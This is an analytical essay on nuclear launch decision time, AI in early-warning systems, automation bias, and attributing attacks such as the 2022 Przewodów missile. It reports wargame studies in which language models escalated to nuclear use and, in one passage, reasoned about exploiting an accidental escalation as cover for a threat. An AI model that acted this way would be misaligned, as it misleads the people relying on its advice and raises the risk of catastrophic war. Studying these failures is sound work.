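A policy of waiting is easy to reverse and hard for an adversary to check. Lowering alert levels is a stronger measure because it changes the weapons so that crews cannot fire them for hours or days. A country might store warheads separately or remove a part from each missile. A president then could not launch those missiles by mistake after a false alarm. The United States already aims its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, which limits the harm from an accidental launch, but crews can enter new targets so quickly that this adds almost no delay.

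In a fail-safe review, a government periodically examines its whole nuclear weapon system for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Such a review may find problems before they cause an alarm. One might have helped before NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. A government can carry out a review alone, without revealing its secrets, so this is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt.

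American and Chinese experts and former officials held their third unofficial meeting on fail-safe reviews in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*. They worked on principles for the reviews and discussed new risks from AI. Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the talks did not commit either government to anything.

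### An order that takes effect later

Admiral James Winnefeld, a former head of NORAD, proposes letting the president order retaliation with a delay of a few hours. Winnefeld (2019) calls this "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. He starts from uncertainty about whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response.

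| | President launches at once | President does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack is real** | Retaliation | Possible failure to retaliate |
| **Attack is not real** | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call |

Winnefeld wants to prevent both a mistaken launch and a failure to respond to a real attack. Under his plan, the president would order a delayed attack by submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order before anyone had fired. If the attack was real and killed him, the forces would carry out the order. If he survived, he could change it as he learned more. He would also keep the option of an immediate launch for when he was certain.

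Winnefeld does not consider bombers a sufficient alternative, even though their crews can turn back, because they are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert and may not survive. He would also keep the land-based missiles, partly in case the submarines' missiles or warheads turned out to have a technical fault. He wants adversaries to know about the delayed option, so that they do not expect to escape retaliation by killing the president.

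The plan's main attraction is that it removes the fear that drives leaders to launch hastily, which is that waiting could leave them unable to respond. It also gives them time to use a direct line. In June 1967 the hotline exchange about the *Liberty* took an hour and a half, which would fit within a delay of a few hours. The president could ask what had happened, wait while the other government questioned its commanders, and check the answer against whether anything had exploded.

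Winnefeld accepts that a mistaken attack could still happen if a president gave an order because of a false warning and then lost the means to cancel it, but he considers this extremely unlikely. His plan might, however, make presidents more willing to give an order, since they would expect to be able to cancel it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president facing a false alarm would launch immediately 2 per cent of the time, but with the new option would instead give a delayed order half the time. If cancellation failed once in a thousand attempts, the plan would cut the risk of a mistaken attack from 2 per cent to 0.05 per cent. It would increase the risk only if cancellation failed more than once in 25 attempts.

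That failure rate seems implausibly high in ordinary peacetime, but less so if someone causes the false alarm deliberately. Falcone and colleagues, who support the plan, admit that a hacker might make several systems show a convincing fake attack and then disrupt communications. They expect the delay and other means of communication to help, since a fake attack would leave most equipment undamaged. Crews would also need to recognise a forged cancellation, because a real attacker would have a strong reason to send one.

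### What waiting could cost

A government that waits out a large attack may lose many of its land-based missiles. For the United States this would be a serious military loss, but its submarines at sea would survive and could still destroy the attacker's country. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. The objection to waiting is much stronger for a country with few submarines or submarines that an enemy can track. Chambers and colleagues expect Russia to resist a deal limited to land-based missiles, because it relies on them more than the United States does. An American decision to wait would also not prevent a mistaken Russian launch.

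Decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces, is a harder problem. Surviving submarines can't retaliate without an order, and Winnefeld himself says that getting one from a successor would be very difficult. A president who expects to die in ten minutes may think that launching now is his only chance to retaliate. Better shelters and a clear succession help, but they offer little protection against an attack from a nearby submarine. The delayed order addresses this problem directly, whereas a simple promise not to launch on warning makes it worse.

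Lower alert levels could also start a race in a crisis. Chambers and colleagues argue that each side would hurry to make its missiles ready again, and that the slower side might be attacked before it had finished. The crisis would also become nuclear earlier. They add that crews who no longer trained for daily alert would lose skill and might make mistakes when ordered to prepare. The danger of a race depends on how much the faster side could destroy. If enough submarines stayed at sea and ready, an attacker would gain little by finishing an hour earlier. But a government that also put its submarines on lower alert would be taking a real risk.

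A known delay might also tempt an adversary to attack. Chambers and colleagues think that the possibility of an American launch within minutes makes a Russian planner less confident of a successful first strike. An attacker who knew that the president would wait could aim to destroy the silos, wreck communications and then demand surrender. This worry is reasonable, but a planner who was certain of retaliation three hours later would have nearly the same reason not to attack. The worry applies mainly if delay makes retaliation less likely, because forces are lost or leaders are killed, and Winnefeld's plan is meant to prevent that.

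Chambers and colleagues conclude that the United States should keep its option to launch quickly and improve everything around it. They interviewed mainly current and former officials of the nuclear system, who may be inclined to trust it. Their reasoning also suggests that speed is needed in fewer cases than their conclusion implies. They say retaliation for a limited nuclear strike could wait hours or days. Deciding within minutes matters mainly in a massive attack on American forces or leaders, which they consider the least likely of the cases they study.

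For a country with secure submarines, the case for giving up launch on warning therefore looks stronger than the case for lowering the alert level of every weapon. Giving up launch on warning would be safer still if the country also had a delayed order or some other dependable way to retaliate after the president's death.

### Automating retaliation

The opposite approach is to make retaliation so fast and certain that the shortage of time hardly matters. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) propose an AI-supported system for which a new president would decide in peacetime how to respond to many possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would assess the warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic, and it would carry out the chosen response without further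 approval. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if they disagreed.

Lowther and McGiffin make a good point that a president who has thought through an attack beforehand will probably decide better than one who first hears his options at minute 9. He could prepare this way without ever using the automatic mode.

Lowther and McGiffin cite the Soviet system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", as a precedent. Perimeter could reportedly launch a semi-automatic strike if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding. A few officers in a deep bunker were still involved. They say Perimeter may have let Soviet leaders wait out an attack, because the leaders knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. In that respect, Perimeter resembles Winnefeld's delayed order more than Lowther and McGiffin's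 own proposal. The automatic mode they propose would respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded, so a false alarm like the one in 1979 could lead directly to a launch.

Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they did not share a fault. Algorithms that receive the same false data may all agree that an attack is under way. The president would also be most likely to switch the system to automatic in a severe crisis, when a message from the adversary could matter most. If Moscow then reported that it had launched a missile by accident, someone in Washington would have to read the message, believe it and switch off the system before it fired.

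## What AI in warning systems does to decision time

AI is entering nuclear command and control at stages before the decision to retaliate, in software that sorts warning data and in decision-support systems that suggest options to the people who still make the decision. No government appears to have built the automatic retaliation system that Lowther and McGiffin propose. In Blair's timetable, an American president has about seven minutes to choose a response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Faster software could lengthen or shorten that period, depending mostly on how officers use the time it saves.

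### What governments have disclosed

American commanders have said the most about AI in warning systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help his command make decisions, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". After a trial in July 2021, General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, said that software which noticed small changes, such as more cars than usual in a car park, could warn leaders of an adversary's move days ahead. Neither general published an error rate, and a successful trial doesn't mean that warning crews now rely on the software.

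Russian officials have said less. The commander of Russia's missile forces has spoken of AI in systems that guard missile bases, but those systems play no part in detecting an attack. President Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping China build an early-warning system, but neither government described the software. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese system comes from the Pentagon. Its 2025 report on China's military cites claims that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a command centre gets the alert within three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China is moving towards launch on warning. If that is right, Chinese leaders will have the same few minutes to decide as American leaders.

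The rest is inference. All three countries probably use some machine learning on satellite and radar data, because the sensors produce far more of it than people can inspect. There is much less reason to think that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps write the assessment a leader hears during a missile alarm, and no public document appears to describe such a use. But a language model could easily influence a slower crisis through intelligence summaries or lists of options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the seven nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

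### Minutes that software can save

After a satellite detects what looks like a missile's exhaust, warning crews have to decide whether it is a real launch, whether anyone announced it, and where the missile is going. Within seconds, software can compare the flash with thousands of earlier launches and fires, check the launch notices, and combine tracks from several sensors. Suppose this cuts the crews' assessment from three minutes to one. Staff could start calling the president at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and he might begin deliberating at minute 8 instead of minute 10. His deadline would stay at minute 17, because it depends on the missiles' flight time and on how long American crews need to launch, so he would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven.

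The extra two minutes come at the beginning, when the evidence is poorest. No algorithm can make ground radars detect the missiles before they rise above the horizon, and in Blair's timetable the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. The extra time helps only if the president is allowed to use it to wait for the radars or ask Moscow a question.

Speed probably helps most with false alarms. In November 1979 fighters took off before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. A program that compared the warning screens with each sensor's own data might have exposed the mistake in seconds, before any aircraft moved and gave Moscow cause for concern.

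### How the saved minutes disappear

Whether the leader gains anything depends on procedure. His gain in deliberation time is

$$G = \Delta - e - b$$

where $\Delta$ is the time the software saves, $e$ is how much earlier his commanders now want the order, and $b$ is the extra time they spend explaining the software's results. Suppose the software saves two minutes. Commanders who want more missiles out of their silos before the warheads land ask for the order at minute 16 instead of minute 17, and the briefing takes a minute and a half longer because there is more to explain. The president now has half a minute less than before. He gets the full two minutes only if a written procedure fixes the deadline where it was and limits the briefing.

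Commanders may well want the order earlier, because they have good military reasons to act faster. Once software can produce an assessment in a minute, an officer who asks for three minutes will look slow. The briefing is just as likely to get longer. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis, amplify their existing blind spots and speed up escalation.

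Automation on both sides would add to the pressure. If American software classifies Russian bomber movements as preparation for war and recommends an alert, Russian software may detect that alert within minutes and recommend a Russian alert in response. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, slow communications confused both sides, but the delays also gave Kennedy a night to think between moves. A government that believes its rival can assess and decide in two minutes also has a reason to shorten its own procedure to match, even if it would prefer to take longer.

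The last difficulty is the lack of data on real nuclear attacks. If software has handled $n$ independent cases without a false alarm, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is under one in 10,000 therefore takes some 30,000 clean cases. Ordinary launches and fires can supply that many, but there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to test on. Developers have to train and test on simulations, so the software learns what its makers expect an attack to look like. The false data of November 1979 came from such a simulation, and software trained on similar exercises might have rated them an excellent match for a real attack.

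Unusual conditions also cause false alarms, as sunlight on clouds did in 1983. AI could itself interfere with a warning or command system. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that such interference with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

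### People who follow the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. Half also had a computer aid. They knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. These students noticed about 59 per cent of the problems the aid missed, against 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students using it followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

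Soldiers have made mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot missile killed an American navy pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

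Knowing more about AI seems to help people judge its advice, but the improvement isn't steady. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from people or from AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore do warning crews more harm than good.

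None of this evidence comes from missile-warning officers, who train for years and see many harmless alerts. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted his warning satellites, which he had reason to think were unreliable. An officer will find it much harder to overrule software that has been correct every day for ten years, so automation bias may increase as the software improves.

### Language models as leaders

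In a different set of experiments, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, played by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Every turn, each player assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Players could choose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action more violent than the player had chosen. Only that player learned that it was an accident.

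At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. The table shows how often each model went past three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
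| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, each time through an accident |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of any other model. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent when there was. In turn 13 of one deadline game, its output included a warning that time pressure could bias its assessments towards the worst case. Six turns later it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

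The deadline in this experiment was a number of turns, so the models had as long to think as before, and the result doesn't quite show that hurried AI is dangerous. With a deadline, a losing player would soon have lost for good and had little reason not to gamble. That position is closer to that of a leader who fears losing his missiles than to that of one who is short of time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The scoring also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, which made restraint a poor way to win.

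The accidents are more relevant to crisis communication. They happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the player responsible could have explained what had happened in its next public statement. In the passages Payne quotes, the models considered exploiting the accident instead. For example, Claude reasoned that its opponent might mistake the accident for part of a deliberate strategy, which would give cover for the nuclear threat Claude was about to make.

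League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same escalation in their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. Their AI players, who set their own goals, avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes came only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the goals written into a game matter more than the model's disposition. This is plausible, but they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't tell which difference between the two games mattered.

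Jensen and colleagues collected far more data, about 380,000 answers. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. One of the eight was GPT-5.2, which had been so destructive in Payne's deadline games.

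Part of the gap between 2 per cent and 95 per cent comes from counting. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

A small rate per answer can therefore add up to a large risk over a long crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules of Payne's game and from each side reacting to the other.

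The more worrying result for anyone thinking of using such a model as an adviser is how unstable the answers were. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once can't know whether the model would give the same advice again, and in a missile alarm he may not have time to check. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike also raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek's by 8.3. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

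In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English.

These experiments are a good way to test whether a model's advice is steady, which so far it is not, but they don't show much about a real crisis, where a person reads the advice and has other sources. The questions from Jensen and colleagues left out private messages to the adversary and requests for more information, the two things a cautious leader would want to try first. Their study also had no human answers for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. All three of Payne's models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of his game with newer ones.

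Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run with language models should not inform plans or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. He would use the games to find faults in AI advisers before anyone relies on them, which seems the right use for such games at present.

### Rules that keep time for people

Most governments respond to these problems by keeping a human in charge, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose an attentive officer would catch 90 per cent of the software's false alarms, but defers to the software 65 per cent of the time, the rate at which the students in 1999 followed wrong instructions. He would then catch only about 32 per cent. The check would be stronger if he had to record his own judgement from the sensor data before seeing the software's, which might take an extra minute. If the two judgements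 differed, the president would hear both.

A minimum review time would stop staff from asking for an order too soon. For an attack with land-based missiles, the rule could be that nobody requests a launch until the ground radars have had a chance to detect the missiles, by about minute 15. That leaves the president two minutes before his deadline. For a missile from a nearby submarine, he would have to decide by minute 5, which leaves almost no time for a minimum review. The rule works much better if he can also give Winnefeld's delayed order, because missing the deadline then does less harm.

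Stock markets provide some evidence that even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. In the main futures market, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices stopped falling and began to recover. But the exchange could impose its pause on every trader, while nobody can impose one on two rival militaries, and either might suspect that the other had kept going. A commander may also be tempted to waive a minimum review time in a severe crisis, when it is needed most, so only the president should have that power.

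Displaying the software's uncertainty is inexpensive but easy to get wrong. Suppose a program is trained on examples of which half are attacks, and it reports a 95 per cent chance that a new signal is an attack. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. The signal then raises the chance of an attack from the earlier starting points of 1 in 10,000 on a quiet day and 1 in 100 in a crisis to only about 0.2 per cent and 16 per cent, respectively. An officer who saw "95%" on his screen would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack in both cases. The display should show the strength of the evidence separately from the starting assumption, and it should warn him when a signal looks unlike anything in the training data.

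The strictest rule would bar any AI output that people can't check in the time left. An officer can check within a minute whether a missile came from a test site named in a launch notice, but ten minutes, and perhaps even ten days, is too short to check a program's estimate that the adversary's leaders have decided on war. The rule would exclude most language-model analysis during a missile alarm but allow it in a crisis that lasts for weeks.

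The barred analysis might be correct, and ignoring a true warning could be disastrous. A sensible compromise is to let unchecked output justify precautions but never a launch. Staff could point another radar at the area, wake the president's advisers or send a question over the hotline. They should choose quiet precautions, since sending bombers into the air could alarm the other side. The compromise does not protect against software that misses an attack, so crews still have to watch the sensors themselves.

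### Pledges on human control

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, but it covers only the last step. Software could select which radar tracks deserve attention, rate the attack as real and rank the president's options, and both governments would still comply as long as the president made the choice. The American nuclear policy of 2022 had gone further by promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, and "informing" should include early warning. But neither text sets a standard for involvement, so an officer who clicks "confirm" after two seconds would satisfy both.

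Governments may have a reason to keep the wording loose. Payne cites an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control.

In early November 2026 it looked as if the United States, Russia and China might agree on something more specific. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) reported that negotiators preparing for the Shenzhen summit were focusing on guardrails for AI in nuclear command, after harder subjects such as the war in Ukraine had largely dropped off the agenda. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) described the aim as an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) added that working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon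 systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. All three relayed the same South China Morning Post article, so they count as one report from unnamed sources, and none mentioned early warning.

The leaders produced the joint statement but no agreement on AI. The declaration of 19 November, printed in People's Daily Online's *Full text* (2026), has only two sentences on nuclear issues. In them, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention AI, warning systems or human control, so it does not include the understanding on human involvement that Bessent reported. The Korea Times reported that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

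Nobody has publicly explained why AI was dropped. The negotiators may have disagreed about it or left it for the promised dialogue. Earlier talks give little reason for confidence in that dialogue. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that China declined to follow up a November 2023 arms control meeting with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and that Washington broke off strategic talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, and the five main nuclear powers had last repeated it together in January 2022, weeks before the invasion.

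On the eve of the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) made more practical suggestions, including a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control, senior-level talks on AI and nuclear risk, and regular fail-safe reviews. The reviews are the most likely of these to improve warning systems, since they could cover both the weapons and the software that sorts the data.

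A dialogue could also start from the 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which requires each side to tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The three governments could extend this duty to China, which is not a party, and to false alarms caused by software. They could also promise not to pass an alarm to a leader based on a program's output alone, but a rival could hardly verify this without seeing the software, which no government will show. Reports of false alarms would be easier to check, at least when the other side had already seen the aircraft take off.

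## Using the time gained to establish who was responsible

A leader who does not have to launch within minutes gains hours or days, which are usually best spent establishing who was responsible. Satellites can do part of that work in about a minute, but other parts have taken governments months, and a few cases remain unsolved.

### What minutes can settle

The infrared satellite that detects a launch also shows where the missile rose from. If it came from a Russian silo field, a Russian crew almost certainly fired it, and the open question is whether Moscow ordered them to. A missile launched from the ocean is harder to attribute, because at least six countries have submarines with ballistic missiles and the launch point doesn't show which country's submarine fired it. Analysts may recognise the type of missile from its flight, and friendly navies can check on their own submarines, but that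 may take hours.

Covert acts usually take much longer. The table shows how soon a government or an official inquiry published its finding in six well-known cases.

| Act | What was clear early | Time to a public finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, March 2010 | The ship had broken in two | 55 days, after a trawler brought up parts of a torpedo |
| Drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants, September 2019 | The types of weapon, from wreckage | 4 days, with the launch site still unknown |
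| Hack of Sony Pictures, November 2014 | Someone had wiped the company's computers | 25 days |
| Hack of the Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Thousands of modems had failed | 75 days |
| North Korea's first nuclear test, October 2006 | Seismic waves, within minutes | 7 days, from radioactive air samples |
| Flash over the southern oceans, September 1979 | A satellite recorded the double flash typical of a nuclear explosion | None |

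Officials often know more than they publish, so these times are upper limits. Washington blamed Iran for the attack on Saudi Arabia the day it happened, but accusations made that quickly rarely come with evidence that a sceptical government can check.

A drone's wreckage shows who made it, but someone else may have launched it. Motive is even harder to establish. More than 30 drones entered Poland in September 2025, and Polish officials blamed Russia within hours, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia sent them there on purpose. Finding the wreckage can also take months. A Russian cruise missile that crossed about 500 kilometres of Poland in December 2022 lay undiscovered in a forest until the following April.

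After a cyber intrusion, investigators can trace the traffic to a computer, but its owner may be another victim. They then compare the attacker's code, servers and habits with earlier attacks, but a careful attacker can plant false clues in all of these. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, and some officials suspected Baghdad. About three weeks later the FBI searched the homes of two Californian teenagers, whose mentor was a young Israeli. If someone makes a warning system show a false attack, other sensors may expose it within minutes, but finding the culprit could take weeks.

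A nuclear explosion of unknown origin would be the worst case. Seismic stations and satellites would locate it almost at once. Aircraft and ground teams would then collect debris, and laboratories would measure its isotopes to learn what the bomb contained and roughly how it worked. For seized nuclear material, international guidance expects the first results within 24 hours, more after a week and the full set after about two months. Debris from an explosion is harder to collect and analyse. To identify the country of origin, laboratories also need a sample for comparison, but governments keep theirs secret, and even a perfect match wouldn't rule out theft.

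### Catalytic war

Slow attribution would help a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight each other. A war that a third party provokes between two others is called a catalytic war, because the third party, like a chemical catalyst, would come through unchanged. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off such a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

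No third party has ever drawn two nuclear powers into a nuclear war, but *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that this is becoming more plausible. The third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon, because it could use AI-assisted hacking to interfere with early-warning satellites and radars, or spread false information during a crisis. Johnson expects AI to put such attacks within reach of less skilled groups. He adds that leaders who face too much data and unfamiliar technology tend to fall back on quick, intuitive judgement.

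Johnson's example is a false report in 2016 by a website called AWD News that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The hoax fooled a minister without using AI, which supports Johnson's point about human judgement. But it led to only one tweet, and a denial ended the matter. Denying a threat is much more convincing than denying an attack, because a threat works only if the government that made it stands by it.

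Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, give reasons to doubt Johnson's case. They think nuclear use is most likely to result from a regional conventional war that escalates. They also think technology alone will rarely decide whether leaders use nuclear weapons, since leaders also weigh politics, strategy and fear, and the same technologies may encourage restraint in some situations. These points weaken Johnson's case less than they seem to, because a third party could wait for a regional war, when a forged alarm would be easiest to believe.

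A more practical obstacle is that a fake missile attack is hard to sustain. The hacker has to fool several kinds of sensor at once, and the deception is exposed after half an hour, when nothing explodes. A government that can wait that long can defeat the deception without knowing who was responsible. AI has become much better at hacking since 2021, but better hacking can't hide the absence of explosions. Waiting helps far less against the original Cold War version, in which the third party explodes a real weapon and the victim has to work out whose it was.

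### The missile at Przewodów

At about 3:40 p.m. on 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a farm in Przewodów, a Polish village about eight kilometres from the border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate Russian strike could have drawn the United States into the war.

About three and a half hours later, Polish media reported that rockets were the reason for an emergency government meeting. Photographs of the debris appeared, and some analysts thought they showed an S-300, a Soviet-designed air-defence missile that Ukraine uses, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). A little over four hours after the impact, the Associated Press sent the alert quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. An unnamed senior American intelligence official had told the agency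 that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Within minutes, commentators were calling for a NATO response.

In the Pentagon (2022) transcript of that afternoon's briefing, the spokesman, Pat Ryder, repeatedly says that he cannot corroborate the reports, and he gives no estimate of how long it will take to find out. Late that evening Poland's foreign ministry said that a "Russian-made missile" had fallen on the village, as CNN (2022) reported. The statement was true but did little to show who had fired the missile, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies both fire Russian-made missiles.

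Suppose an official thinks at this stage that there is an 80 per cent chance that Russia fired the missile. The missile would certainly be Russian-made if Russia had fired it, and there is perhaps a 95 per cent chance that it would be Russian-made if Ukraine had. The ministry's statement therefore raises his estimate only to 81 per cent. Suppose instead he learns that the missile's path leads back to Ukrainian-held territory, which he would expect 5 per cent of the time if Russia had fired it and 90 per cent of the time if Ukraine had. His estimate then falls from 80 per cent to 18 per cent.

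Tracking data seems to have helped establish who was responsible. A NATO aircraft over Poland had reportedly followed the missile on its radar. About eleven hours after the impact, President Biden told reporters in Bali that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Explosion and Loss of Life* (2022). This did not clear Russian forces, because they were also firing from outside Russia. But three American officials said that Ukraine had probably fired the missile at an incoming Russian one, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. The next day, the Associated Press admitted that its alert blaming Russian missiles had been wrong, according to Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022).

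Meanwhile General Mark Milley's staff had tried and failed to reach Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. Three weeks earlier the two men had agreed to keep their lines of communication open, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2022). AP's *Russia didn’t take US phone call after Poland missile strike* (2022) notes that Milley did not elaborate on the attempts, so it is unclear whether Gerasimov refused the call. Publicly, Russia's defence ministry called the accusation a provocation. The next day it added that its strikes had come no closer than 35 kilometres to the Polish border and that the photographs showed parts of a Ukrainian S-300. The claim about the photographs was correct and others could check it, but it would have been more useful if Gerasimov had made it to Milley on the first evening.

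About 27 hours after the impact, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin said American information supported the Polish president's preliminary view that the missile was most likely a Ukrainian air-defence missile. In CNN's *Pentagon Holds Press Briefing On War In Ukraine* (2022), Milley says investigators are still collecting debris and flight-path data. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denied that the missile was Ukrainian and asked to see the evidence and join the inquiry. In September 2023, Polish prosecutors concluded that it was a stray Ukrainian S-300 and complained that Ukraine had not cooperated.

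A formal answer took ten months, but the allies needed only a usable one, which took eleven hours. Biden and the leaders of eight allied countries had agreed to support Poland's inquiry and wait for more information before deciding what to do, according to Axios' *Biden holds emergency talks with world leaders on Poland explosion* (2022). Waiting was easy in this case, though, because one conventional missile had killed two people and no allied leader feared losing his forces by waiting until morning.

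### The false alerts of November 2026

It is still uncertain who sent the false nuclear warnings of November 2026. The first reached users of Ukraine's Air Alert app at 10:48 p.m. Kyiv time on 1 November, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). The messages warned of radiation, a chemical attack, street fighting in Kyiv and an approaching Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. About three hours later, users of the Russian emergencies ministry's app in at least ten regions received warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way. The hackers said the warheads were carried by the P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones.

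The alerts came at a bad time, as a six-day local ceasefire in southern Ukraine was expiring and Ukrainian officials were warning of another large Russian strike. But both governments quickly learned that no nuclear attack was under way. About twenty minutes after the first alert, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) was already reporting that Ukraine's air force thought someone had hacked the app. The main siren systems in both countries kept working normally.

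AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) reports that Ukraine's air force blamed Russia, pointing out that the alerts were in Russian. This is weak evidence because many Ukrainians also write Russian. Nuclear-news' *Hackers send fake nuclear threat alert to Ukraine emergency app* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes messages in Ukrainian and misspelt English. Wilkins guessed that someone outside the war had attacked both countries.

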